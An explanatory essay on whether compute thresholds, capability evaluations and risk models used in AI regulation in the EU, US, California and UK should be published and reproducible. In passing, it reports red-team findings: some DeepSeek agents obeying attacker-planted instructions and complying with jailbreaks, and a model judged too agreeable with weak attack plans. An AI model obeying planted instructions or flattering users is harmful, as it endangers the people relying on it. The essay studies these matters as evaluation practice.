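# Should the risk and threshold models used in AI regulation be open and reproducible?

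## What are these models, and what would it mean to open one?

Governments that regulate artificial intelligence have to decide which AI systems to scrutinize and how closely. For the large general-purpose systems behind chatbots and coding agents, they use three instruments. A compute threshold applies legal duties to an AI model once its training has used more than a set number of arithmetic operations. A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software. A risk model is a chain of assumptions and calculations that uses capabilities or other inputs to estimate how likely harm is and how large it would be. Climate economists, central banks and bank regulators have all faced the question of whether to publish their models in a form that outsiders can check and rerun, and governments now face it with these three instruments.

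The word "model" has two meanings in this debate. An AI model is the trained system. A regulatory model is the set of equations, data and judgements a government uses to decide what to do about that system, and it is open when the government publishes its equations, data and code. Whether a regulatory model is open does not depend on whether the AI models it covers are "open-weight", meaning that anyone can download their trained parameters.

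The three instruments work in sequence. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) proposes using a threshold to pick out the AI models worth examining, then examining them through evaluations and risk assessments, and basing a developer's required safety measures only on those later results. Suppose an AI model passes the threshold and evaluators find that it helps beginners with one step in making a weapon. To turn that finding into a risk estimate, someone still has to assume how many people would try, how many other steps they would still have to complete, how much harm one success would do and how well public institutions would cope. Multiplying such figures together gives a very simple risk model, in which a tenfold error in one assumption makes the estimate wrong by a factor of ten.

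### Counting the compute

An AI model of this kind consists of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and it learns from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The usual approximation for the compute needed to train it is

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is the number of operations, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from counting operations per parameter per token: about two to run the token through the AI model, and about four more to work back through it and correct the parameters. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give this formula for dense AI models, in which every parameter works on every token.

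For an AI model with 400 billion parameters and 4 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^12) = 9.6 × 10^24 operations. This is 4% below the EU's threshold of 10^25, above which the law presumes "systemic risk" and extra duties begin. Counting 5% more compute for the same AI model would raise the total to 1.008 × 10^25, which is over the threshold.

Another 5% could come from synthetic data, which is text that an AI model generates for use in training. Generating text takes only the two forward operations per parameter per token, so if the developer had the same AI model write 600 billion tokens of training text, that would add 2 × (4 × 10^11) × (6 × 10^11) = 4.8 × 10^23 operations, the missing 5%. The Commission's guidelines require the developer to count this compute, including the compute for discarded samples, unless the synthetic data are publicly accessible.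 Whether the AI model crosses the threshold can therefore depend on whether the developer makes the synthetic data public.

Experts also disagree about which computation to count. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the main large run, and not later refinements. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) would start from all computation that directly updates the final parameters. They would leave out the computation used to generate most synthetic data, because other developers could reuse that data, but they concede that the preamble to the EU law lists synthetic data generation as something to count.

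Instead of using the formula, the developer could estimate operations from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds of use, each chip's peak speed and the share of peak speed achieved. Ten thousand chips, each with a peak of 989 trillion operations a second, running for 28 days at 40% of peak, perform about 9.6 × 10^24 operations. At 42% they pass 10^25. Erben and colleagues put the usual range for that share at 20% to 60%, and the Commission assumes 50% in two of its own worked examples. Comparing 23 pairs of estimates, Erben and colleagues found that the formula and the hardware method differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. They suggest reporting both and taking the geometric mean. If the hardware count for the 400-billion-parameter model were 1.4 times the formula's, that mean would be about 1.14 × 10^25, which is over the threshold. The Commission instead accepts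 any method the provider judges accurate to within 30%, a tolerance several times wider than the gap between this model's formula count and the threshold.

A real AI model is almost as close to the EU line of 10^25 operations. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) describes an open-weight system from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with 1.6 trillion parameters, trained on 33 trillion tokens. It is a "mixture of experts", which uses only some of its parameters, here 49 billion, on any given token. The formula puts pre-training at 9.7 × 10^24 operations if it counts only these active parameters, and at about 3.2 × 10^26, more than thirty times the line, if it counts them all. Erben and colleagues count only active parameters, which is surely right, since idle ones perform no operations. But that leaves the AI model just 3% below the line before any post-training, which took roughly a fifth of the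 compute for an earlier DeepSeek system. DeepSeek-AI trained separate specialists in mathematics, coding and other fields, then distilled them into one AI model, and the Commission's list of compute that need not be counted includes the training of "parent" models used in distillation. DeepSeek-AI gives no total for compute. Whether the system crosses the line may depend on how a lawyer reads that exclusion.

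Proponents of thresholds answer that precision hardly matters. Erben and colleagues point out that thresholds work on a scale of tenfold steps, and Heim and Koessler note that the compute used in the largest runs has been growing about fourfold a year, so growth soon outweighs differences in measurement. This is convincing for the most advanced AI models, which are so far above 10^25 that they would exceed it under any counting rule. It is less convincing for developers of less advanced models, many of whom are now affected. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that tens of AI models were likely to cross the EU threshold within months. For their developers, publishing the number without the counting rules would leave out the most important part of the rule.

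### Why start with compute at all?

Regulators use training compute mostly because they can have the figure early. Companies plan large training runs carefully, so they can estimate the compute before training starts, when there is no AI model to test. Heim and Koessler add that compute is easy to calculate and that outsiders, such as the cloud companies that rent out the chips, can check it without seeing how the model works. Compute also rises with the cost of training. On their 2024 estimates, a run of 10^25 operations cost about $7 million and one of 10^26 about $70 million, so a high threshold exempts universities and small firms. A developer that cuts compute to avoid the rule will generally end up with a worse model, while one that needs a lower score on a particular benchmark may be able to arrange it easily. The Commission gives a simpler reason, which is that compute combines a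 model's size and the amount of its training data in a single number that providers can estimate without much trouble.

Compute is linked to risk through scaling laws, the observed regularity that AI models trained with more compute make smaller prediction errors. Smaller errors tend to go with greater capabilities, and greater capabilities tend to go with greater risk. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that each of these three correlations is loose and that together they make compute a "very crude proxy for risk", so they insist that it serve only as an initial filter. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, reaches the same view. Erben and colleagues agree in substance, but Heim also co-wrote their study, so their agreement is weaker evidence than an independent finding would be.

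The critics think compute thresholds are too unreliable even to serve as a filter. Sara Hooker, the researcher most often cited against thresholds, calls the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing", as quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). One cause is better algorithms, which contribute as much as a doubling of compute every nine months, according to research cited in the law journal article. At that pace, three years after a legislature sets a threshold, an AI model just below it can do what would have taken sixteen times as much compute when the threshold was set. Another cause is refinement after pre-training, which can improve an AI model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would, at a small fraction of the cost, according to estimates that Heim and Koessler cite.

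*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the EU threshold, a since-revoked American threshold of 10^26 operations and the emerging British approach all leave out the compute used when people run an AI model. A model that reasons at length, or produces many answers and keeps the best, might need only 10^24 operations of training to do what would otherwise take 10^26. These figures are illustrative, not measured, but compute during use can substitute for training compute, and developers now rely on this heavily. Ansari still wants to keep thresholds as a pre-screen.

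Lowering the compute threshold would cover some of the models it misses, but would also disrupt some ordinary uses of AI. *Small models, big threats* (2026) compares the compute needed for several harmful campaigns with that needed for ordinary work such as transcribing calls, filtering spam and predicting protein structures. It finds that limits strict enough to stop the harmful uses would also disrupt much of the ordinary work. Erben and colleagues instead want to raise the EU threshold to 10^26, so that regulators can concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced AI models. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) finds that researchers disagree about compute thresholds. Some favour them, some reject them, and others accept them only alongside measures closer to the risk itself.

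If the proponents are right that compute is only a filter, most of the regulatory judgement happens later, in the evaluation and the risk model. Both are much harder for an outsider to check than the multiplication used to estimate compute.

### The parts that can be open or closed

A government can publish some parts of a model and withhold others, and what outsiders can do with the model depends on which parts it withholds.

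| Part | Example | What outsiders cannot do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold number | 10^25 operations | Tell which AI models the rule covers |
| Reasons for it | Why 10^25 and not 10^26 | Argue that the line is in the wrong place |
| Equations | 6 × P × D, or the way a risk model combines its inputs | See which assumption drives the answer |
| Data | Token counts, chip hours, records of past attacks | Check the inputs |
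| Code | The software that runs a test or calculation | Find errors, and choices the equations leave out |
| Test questions | The tasks evaluators set an AI model | Judge whether the test fits the danger |
| Results | Scores and risk estimates, with their uncertainty | Compare AI models, or query an odd finding |
| Final decision | A ruling on one AI model, with its grounds | See whether officials followed their own method |

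The EU has disclosed some parts of its threshold models but not others. The 10^25 threshold is public, but the reasons for it are less clear. Erben and colleagues, writing for the Commission's own research centre, could say only that legislators "likely" meant to capture the most advanced AI models of the day. The Commission explained more about its lower threshold of 10^23, which helps decide whether an AI model counts as general-purpose. Its guidelines list eight AI models of roughly a billion parameters and show the calculation for each, so readers can redo the arithmetic. But the Commission withholds the AI models' names, so readers cannot easily check the inputs. The threshold also depended on the choice of examples. An earlier draft included several AI models below 10^23. The Commission dropped them as unrepresentative, because non-commercial groups had trained them purely for research,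 and changed the threshold. Readers could not have worked out that judgement from the calculations alone, but the Commission disclosed it in a footnote.

A regulator publishes something by putting it where anyone can read it, but a result is reproducible only if an outsider can obtain it again from the same inputs and method. A long public report that leaves out its data doesn't allow this, and neither does a public formula without public inputs. Compute estimates usually have the second problem. Erben and colleagues observe that, among the makers of recent reasoning systems, only DeepSeek had shared detailed information about training methods or compute. Even when a result is reproducible, people can rerun 6 × P × D and get 9.6 × 10^24 every time without learning anything about whether the AI model is dangerous.

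Under controlled access, approved outsiders inspect the material but agree to keep parts of it confidential. An auditor could check a developer's declared compute against a cloud company's records while the design of the AI model stayed secret. The auditor could then reproduce the calculation, but everyone else would have to trust the auditor. Another compromise is a held-out test, where the regulator can publish the method and scoring but keep the questions from the developers whose AI models will be tested.

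Three concerns drive most arguments about how open these models should be. Accountability means that the public and the firms bound by a rule can find out how officials reached a decision and challenge it. Gaming means changing what a model measures, or how it measures it, to get a better regulatory result without reducing the risk. Expert capture means that the few people or firms able to build, run or criticise a model control the regulatory judgement based on it.

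## How open are the models that governments use now?

The European Union publishes its compute threshold and the rules for counting compute, but developers report the figures for each AI model to it privately. The US federal government has classified its test and its threshold. California has a public threshold and requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments. The United Kingdom has no threshold, and its testing institute chooses what to release.

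| Part | European Union | US federal government | California | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Public: 10^25 operations | Classified | Public: 10^26 operations | None |
| Method | Public counting rules; developers design their own risk models | Classified benchmark | Short public counting rule; developers design their own risk models | Public testing software; methods partly public |
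| Figures for each AI model | Go to the Commission | Not public | No duty to publish compute | Not public |
| Test questions | Developers choose them | Classified | Developers choose them | Some public |
| Results | Full report to the Commission, public summary where necessary | Go to developers and researchers "as appropriate" | Developers publish summaries, with redactions | Institute publishes a selection |
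| Decision on an AI model | Commission must publish a list | No duty to publish | No official decision | No official decision |

### Europe's public threshold

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on AI models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities at least equal to those of the most advanced AI models. Because no single measurement establishes this, the Act presumes it of any AI model trained with more than 10^25 operations. The provider may contest the presumption, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains. The European Commission may also designate an AI model below the threshold, using criteria that include the number of parameters, benchmark results and the number of business users. An annex to the Act lists these criteria but gives them no weights, so an outsider who had every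 figure about an AI model could apply the threshold but not predict a designation.

Providers estimate their AI models' compute themselves. They must notify the Commission within two weeks once a model meets the threshold, or once they expect it to, and include the estimate and their method, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. The public does not see these notifications, but the Act requires the Commission to publish a list of AI models with systemic risk, leaving out trade secrets, so the public should at least learn which models the rule covers.

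Companies that modify other firms' AI models may also have to count compute. Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* gives the rule of thumb that a company becomes a provider in its own right if its modification takes more than a third of the compute that trained the original. Often the company can't find out that figure. If the original is a model with systemic risk, the limit is then a third of the systemic-risk threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Suppose the original took 3 × 10^25 operations and the modification takes 5 × 10^24. The modification is well under a third of the original's compute, but a company that doesn't know the original figure has to use the lower limit, exceeds it, and takes on a provider's duties. A developer that keeps its compute secret can therefore leave its customers with duties they would otherwise not have.

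The counting rules are public, but their interpretation is still unsettled. Technology's Legal Edge reads the guidelines to mean that a small AI model distilled from a large one inherits the large one's compute, at least for deciding whether the small model counts as general-purpose. That reading is hard to reconcile with the exclusion for "parent" models, which may determine DeepSeek-V4's status. Because the rules are public, though, lawyers can at least find this problem and argue about it.

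Much less is public beyond the threshold. Providers of AI models with systemic risk must evaluate the models and assess and reduce the risks. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary document that the Commission accepts as a way of showing compliance, explains how to do this. It names four risks that every signatory must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. For each risk, the provider develops scenarios for how the harm could happen, tests the AI model, estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, and compares the result with risk tiers it defined beforehand. The code therefore requires providers to use a risk model but doesn't supply one. Two providers could both follow the code and get the same test scores, yet reach different conclusions because they made different assumptions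 about attackers.

Signatories to the code send the Commission's AI Office a framework describing their general approach and a report on each AI model. They must publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may leave out anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The provider initially judges what is necessary. Meta refused to sign the code, so it has to show the Commission that it complies in another way.

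### The 2026 dispute over a number from 2023

EU legislators settled on a threshold of 10^25 operations in negotiations that ended in December 2023, when GPT-4 was one of very few AI models above it. Bertuzzi reported that by April 2026 tens of AI models were about to cross it. A year earlier, in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Kumar and Manning had estimated, with 90% confidence, that between 103 and 306 AI models would exceed the threshold by the end of 2028, and that each year would add more than the year before.

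The Commission can change the threshold without new legislation, so the dispute is about whether it should. Raising the threshold to 10^26, as Erben and colleagues propose, would help for a while. But Kumar and Manning expected 45 to 148 AI models to exceed even that threshold by the end of 2028, several times the 10 to 20 that Erben and colleagues want regulators to focus on. Kumar and Manning also tested a relative threshold, which would cover every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. Their median forecast under that rule stayed at 14 to 16 new models a year.

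A relative threshold would be less open, however. Anyone can compare an estimate with the fixed threshold of 10^25, but to apply a relative one, outsiders would need to know the compute of the largest run in the world, which its developer probably would not publish. The Commission could solve this by announcing an official figure each year, though outsiders would have to trust it.

The best argument for keeping the threshold at 10^25 is that an AI model capable of serious harm in 2023 has not become safer because others have overtaken it. That argument works only if legislators chose 10^25 as a level of danger. If they meant only to pick out the most advanced AI models of the day, as Erben and colleagues suspect, the number is out of date and should change. Because there is no clear official reason for the threshold, each side can claim to be defending its original purpose.

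### America's classified threshold

The United States once had a public threshold of its own, 10^26 operations, set in a presidential order that has since been revoked. The new threshold is based on what an AI model can do. On 2 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which gave officials 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process" to assess the cyber capabilities of AI models. They were to use the same process to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence, makes the determination after consulting other officials.

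The order describes the benchmarking process as "classified". Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the threshold is classified too. The order lets officials share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but does not require anyone to publish the questions, the passing score or the names of the AI models that reach it.

The same section of the order calls for a voluntary framework under which a developer could ask whether an AI model under development would be covered, give the government access to it, and help choose the "trusted partners" that get it early. The government's access would last up to 30 days before the developer plans to release the AI model to *other trusted partners*, a release that could come well before the public one. Press accounts usually describe the access more broadly, as lasting up to 30 days before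 release.

The order also rules out using this section to create a mandatory licence, but *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. If that is right, its secrecy matters more, because a firm that dislikes the terms can decline a voluntary review but must accept a licence.

#### The testing centre goes quiet

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, evaluates AI models and has published some of its findings, including a 2025 comparison of DeepSeek's systems with American ones. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, partly in classified environments, according to AI Law Wiki (2026).

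The Wall Street Journal then reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its reviews while the government put the order into effect, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. If the report is accurate, the instruction goes further than the order's text, which classifies a benchmarking process for cyber capabilities and does not mention CAISI's public reports. CAISI's work also covers subjects that have little to do with hacking.

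#### A framework that officials finished and withheld

On 3 August the White House announced that it had completed the framework on time, but would not describe its contents or name those who had seen it. Axios reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft. A White House official told Axios that officials would not necessarily "broadcast" a document to everyone just because it was unclassified. The next day, government staff went through the framework with invited companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reports that Nvidia staff took part and that companies without an invitation were left uninformed.

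People who had attended the meetings or heard about them gave fuller details. According to Axios' *Scoop*, the framework defines a covered frontier model as one that is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. It does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". During the government's review, developers would limit their own employees' access to the AI model, keep it in a high-security environment and log everyone who used it.

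The closed-source condition keeps open-weight AI models out of the framework, however capable they are. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported the same exemption in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. The exemption may not last, because officials told companies at the August meeting that they were considering adding open-weight AI models, as Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP*. For now, an open-weight AI model could pass the NSA's benchmark for dangerous cyber skills and still fall outside the review. So even if the benchmark and threshold were published in full, outsiders would also need to see the framework to tell which AI models the government reviews.

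The secrecy also makes it harder for companies to plan. A developer can tell before training whether it will cross a compute threshold, but under the American system it has to ask officials. Axios found that companies wanted clarity early, but people familiar with the August discussions said officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. By then a developer has made most of its design decisions. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that some smaller firms complained because they can't tell what officials are looking for, while large firms that saw the draft can at least guess.

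#### The records lawsuit

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, the federal law on access to government records, and sued on 1 September. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) gives the group's view that the executive branch now chooses which companies can release products, without oversight from Congress or the public. That month, more than two dozen organizations from the left and right, including Public Citizen and the free-market R Street Institute, also asked the White House to publish the framework, Semafor reported.

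The government answered on 30 October that it had found 30 records, 60 pages in all, and would not release any part of them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the index that officials supplied. One record is the framework itself, a seven-page document dated 31 July, and another is a seven-page draft of an executive order, dated 24 May, which officials cite as the record of their legal authority. The remaining 28 records are emails and one letter, 46 pages in all, that tell AI companies which trusted partners may have early access. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that officials refused despite their September agreement with Protect Democracy.

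Officials withheld the framework partly under the law's first exemption, which protects properly classified national security information. That is hard to reconcile with the White House official's defense in August, which referred to unclassified documents. Officials may have classified all or part of the framework, or the official may have been speaking imprecisely. As of early November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on whether the exemptions apply. Publishing a hacking test could plausibly help attackers, but it is much less obvious that publishing a seven-page statement of who may take part, and on what terms, would.

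#### December's auditors

The latest American step adds checking but little openness. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed, in a voluntary accord with the White House, to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), each company is also to form an internal safety team and announce a roadmap for technical controls by the same date. By 31 January each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will try to convene an independent committee of its board to check whether it is complying.

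The White House has published this list but not the framework. The list includes no commitment to publish the auditors' findings and no deadline for their work. Each company will also choose its own auditor.

### What the states make developers publish

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained an AI model using more than 10^26 operations, including those used to refine it later. Its main duties fall on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they decide whether an AI model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and what they will do if so. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Before releasing a new AI model, large developers must also publish a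 summary of their risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

Developers may redact trade secrets and material that could endanger security. They must then describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. This rule is useful because readers can at least see that something is missing. Developers send the state's emergency services office their assessments of risks from AI models they use only internally, and the public can't request these assessments.

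Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025. As later amended, it closely follows California's law and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, while California usually gives 15 days, and it creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of an emerging consensus, in the states and abroad, that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks. Publication makes a developer's promises enforceable. California, for example, can fine a company that breaks its own framework. Publication is less useful for checking the risk estimate, because a developer may report in a summary that it judged the risk acceptable without giving the number of attackers it assumed or the chance that each would succeed. California and Europe both publish their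 simple thresholds, while developers keep the detailed risk models.

A draft federal law, the Great American AI Act, could override three state laws on frontier developers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the draft limits the term "frontier developer" to firms with more than $50 million in revenue, whereas the state laws use revenue only to identify large developers. The draft also drops the requirement that the harm come from a single incident.

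### Britain's selective publication

The UK's AI Security Institute tests AI models by agreement with their developers and cannot block a release, so there is no British threshold to publish and no formal decision that a developer could appeal. The institute does publish other material, which is often more useful to researchers elsewhere than a threshold would be. In 2024 it released Inspect, its software for running evaluations, under an open licence, so anyone can examine the code or run their own tests with it. It also publishes research papers, some results on individual AI models, and a *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), which draws on tests of more than 30 systems.

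The institute holds back much of the rest. It says it keeps details of its methods confidential to prevent people from manipulating the tests, and that it publishes only a selection of results, leaving out commercial and national security information. Unlike secrecy about test questions, selective publication can leave readers unable to tell whether the published evaluations are typical, because they don't know which ones were left out. A list of every evaluation the institute completed, with results withheld where necessary, would help and would reveal very little.

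### What Congress might change

Three bills before Congress would create a new regulator for advanced AI within the Commerce Department, establish a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous AI models. None is law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

| Bill | Who tests | Power over release |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organizations | Government can block dangerous AI models, but there are no binding federal safety standards |
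| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | Developers need approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside AI companies | Government sets safety standards and can block release |

The clearest disclosure terms come from an earlier version of the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July. Its requirements varied with the developer's size and included model cards (short documents describing an AI model and its tests), risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). That version would have set uniform national standards to avoid differing state rules. Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill, and none of the three bills now overrides stronger state laws, so California's publication duties would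 survive where they go further than the federal ones.

The MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals would expand access more than they would expand publication. Verifiers or government staff would see AI models that outsiders cannot, which is controlled access in the sense used here. Hashim and colleagues regard MONITOR's licensing as, in effect, a formal version of what the Trump administration already does. A law could improve on present practice just by stating publicly who decides and on what grounds, even if the tests stayed secret.

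The SAFE AI Act would also create a new kind of threshold by letting CAISI require companies to keep to limits on how fast their AI models' capabilities grow, or on the inputs they use to develop them. Somebody would have to define a unit of capability, choose a starting point and decide how much growth is too much. Those choices would involve far more judgement than counting operations, and a company that CAISI told to slow down would want to see the calculation. Most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months, which leaves some time to decide whether the company, or anyone else, could see it.

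## Can outsiders reproduce an AI evaluation or risk estimate?

An outsider needs the same AI model, prompts, tools, time and computing limits, test questions, scoring rules and number of attempts to repeat a capability evaluation. Developers and governments rarely supply all of these, and they often have good reasons not to when the test concerns a dangerous ability. Risk estimates are even harder to repeat because they also depend on expert judgement.

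### What a rerun needs

Reproducing an evaluation requires the same AI model, which can be hard to get. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude systems, offers its most capable model in two forms, described in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable is available to everyone but has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while organizations have to apply for Mythos. Fable's safeguards interfere with testing. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August Anthropic cut the biology blocks on an earlier Fable by about 85% but still barred work such as virology and toxicology. An outsider who gave that version a virology test would mostly have measured the blocks rather than the underlying model's abilities.

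Access to Mythos would not be enough to reproduce every test. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, a public account of how it tested the model, Anthropic reports that it took several biology scores from an earlier snapshot saved during development. It had removed that snapshot's safeguards against harmful answers. With the safeguards in place, refusals would have lowered the scores. An outsider would need the same snapshot to repeat those tests. Developers also replace versions quickly. Anthropic replaced Mythos 5.1 after about ten weeks, and once a developer withdraws a version, outsiders can't test it again unless its weights were published and somebody kept a copy.

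The software used to run a test also affects the score. Anthropic recently updated its software for the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of multiple-choice questions with images. With the old software, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.56. With the new software, Opus 5 scored 0.55 and Mythos 5 scored 0.59. Anthropic does not consider these differences meaningful, which is reasonable given their size, but an outsider using the old software would have reported the opposite ranking.

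Evaluators also have to decide how much effort to put into drawing out an AI model's abilities. In one test, Mythos 5.1 studied measurements of RNA sequences, predicted the scores of other sequences and designed new ones. It had two hours of tool use and a million tokens. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the card, questions whether that was enough. The human participants had two to three hours. The reviewers valued comparable scientists' time at $150 to $250 an hour and a million tokens at $50. By those figures, a human attempt cost 6 to 15 times as much as the AI model's tokens, more than the reviewers' own estimate of 2 to 10 times. Small reporting errors can also mislead. Two days after publishing its June *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic corrected the effort setting it had reported for Fable 5's best result on a simulated business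 task from "max" to "high".

Developers have two reasons to withhold test questions. The first is that publishing them would spoil the test, because AI models could learn the answers in training. The RNA sequences came from a company, Dyno Therapeutics, that has never published them, so no model could have learned the answers this way. The second is that some questions are dangerous in themselves. One of Anthropic's tests asks the AI model to design DNA fragments that would get past the screening done by gene synthesis companies, and a good answer would help an attacker.

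Anthropic acknowledges that the automatic scorer for that DNA test may reject designs that would work and accept some that would not, and plans to retire the test. An outsider with the questions and the scorer could reproduce the published result, in which Mythos 5.1 met all five criteria for one of ten pathogens, and still not know whether any of the designs would work.

Lastly, AI models give different answers on different attempts. Anthropic ran the RNA test eight times, and one attempt beat the best human participant. If an AI model has a one-in-ten chance of doing that on each attempt, it has a 57% chance (1 − 0.9^8) of doing it at least once in eight. Two laboratories that each ran the same eight-attempt test would then disagree about half the time on whether the AI model had beaten the best human. Averages vary less, and Anthropic uses them for its formal comparison with people, but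 readers still need to know how many attempts there were and whether the developer reported them all.

Automated tests can be cheap enough for a university to rerun. In another of the card's tests, the AI model predicts whether altered shells of a harmless virus will assemble properly. Anthropic ran it in five set-ups, with eight attempts at each and an allowance of two million tokens per attempt, or up to 80 million tokens in all. Using the full allowance would cost $3,200 at Mythos 5.2's output price of $40 per million tokens. The test would also need up to 960 hours on an advanced chip.

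Tests with people cost far more. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) found that Anthropic was the only one of seven AI companies to have reported a controlled trial of whether its model helped people plan a biological attack. That trial used groups of eight to ten people and lasted up to two days.

### The government's evaluation of DeepSeek

In 2025, before it reportedly paused its public reports, the US testing centre CAISI published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models. It compared them on 19 benchmarks with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4, and the American models did better on almost every measure, according to GovConExec. CAISI's parent agency, NIST, said in its announcement, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, that security weaknesses and censorship in DeepSeek's models may endanger application developers,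 consumers and national security.

BABL AI's *U.S. Evaluation Finds China’s DeepSeek AI Models Lagging, Risky* reports that when the models worked as agents, DeepSeek's R1-0528 was 12 times as likely as the American systems to obey malicious instructions planted by an attacker. In tests of jailbreaking, or using tricks to get past a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure system complied with 94% of malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American systems.

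DeepSeek's AI models are open-weight, so outsiders can test exactly the versions that CAISI tested. They can do the same for gpt-oss, but they depend on the developers for access to the other three American systems. To reproduce the security figures, they would also need the malicious requests, the tricks used on the models, and the rule for deciding whether a model had complied, since a partial or useless answer could count either way. They would also need the rates behind the ratio of 12, which could mean 12% against 1% or 60% against 5%.

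Reproducibility matters more than usual for these tests because the government that ran them also had a policy to promote. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, said the results show "why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted," according to GovConExec. The gaps are so large that a rerun might well confirm them, but readers who distrust the department will want to see one.

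### Checking a finding that an AI model is safe enough

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. An AI model reaches the lower one if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it could replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic revised the higher threshold in 2026, according to its August *Risk Report* (2026), so findings under the old and new wording are not directly comparable.

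In November, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the CB-2 threshold. It had reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 in September, and the Mythos 5.1 card explains the reasoning at length.

Most of the automated results for Mythos 5.1 were high. It scored 0.58 on the virology test, where human experts averaged 0.221. On the RNA task, it beat the 75th percentile of 57 skilled human participants at design and the 90th percentile at prediction. It also did better than a specialized protein AI model at predicting which virus shells would assemble. Readers can compare these scores with the levels Anthropic had published as notable for each test. But they can't determine from the scores whether the model crossed CB-2, because Anthropic treats high scores as necessary but not sufficient for crossing it.

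The finding depends mainly on experts who tried to plan attacks with the AI model's help. They reported that it rarely produced new ideas, agreed too readily with weak plans, sometimes misdescribed published research and presented guesses as firm numbers. On a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 means help comparable to that of a world-leading expert, the biologists' median rating was 2. Two of the three chemists rated it about as useful as a knowledgeable specialist, while the third gave it 0. Anthropic publishes the scale and a chart of the individual ratings, but not the conversations or attack plans that the ratings were based on. Withholding them is sensible because some of the plans might work, but it leaves readers unable to tell whether the chemist who gave a 0 had found a serious weakness or had used the AI model badly.

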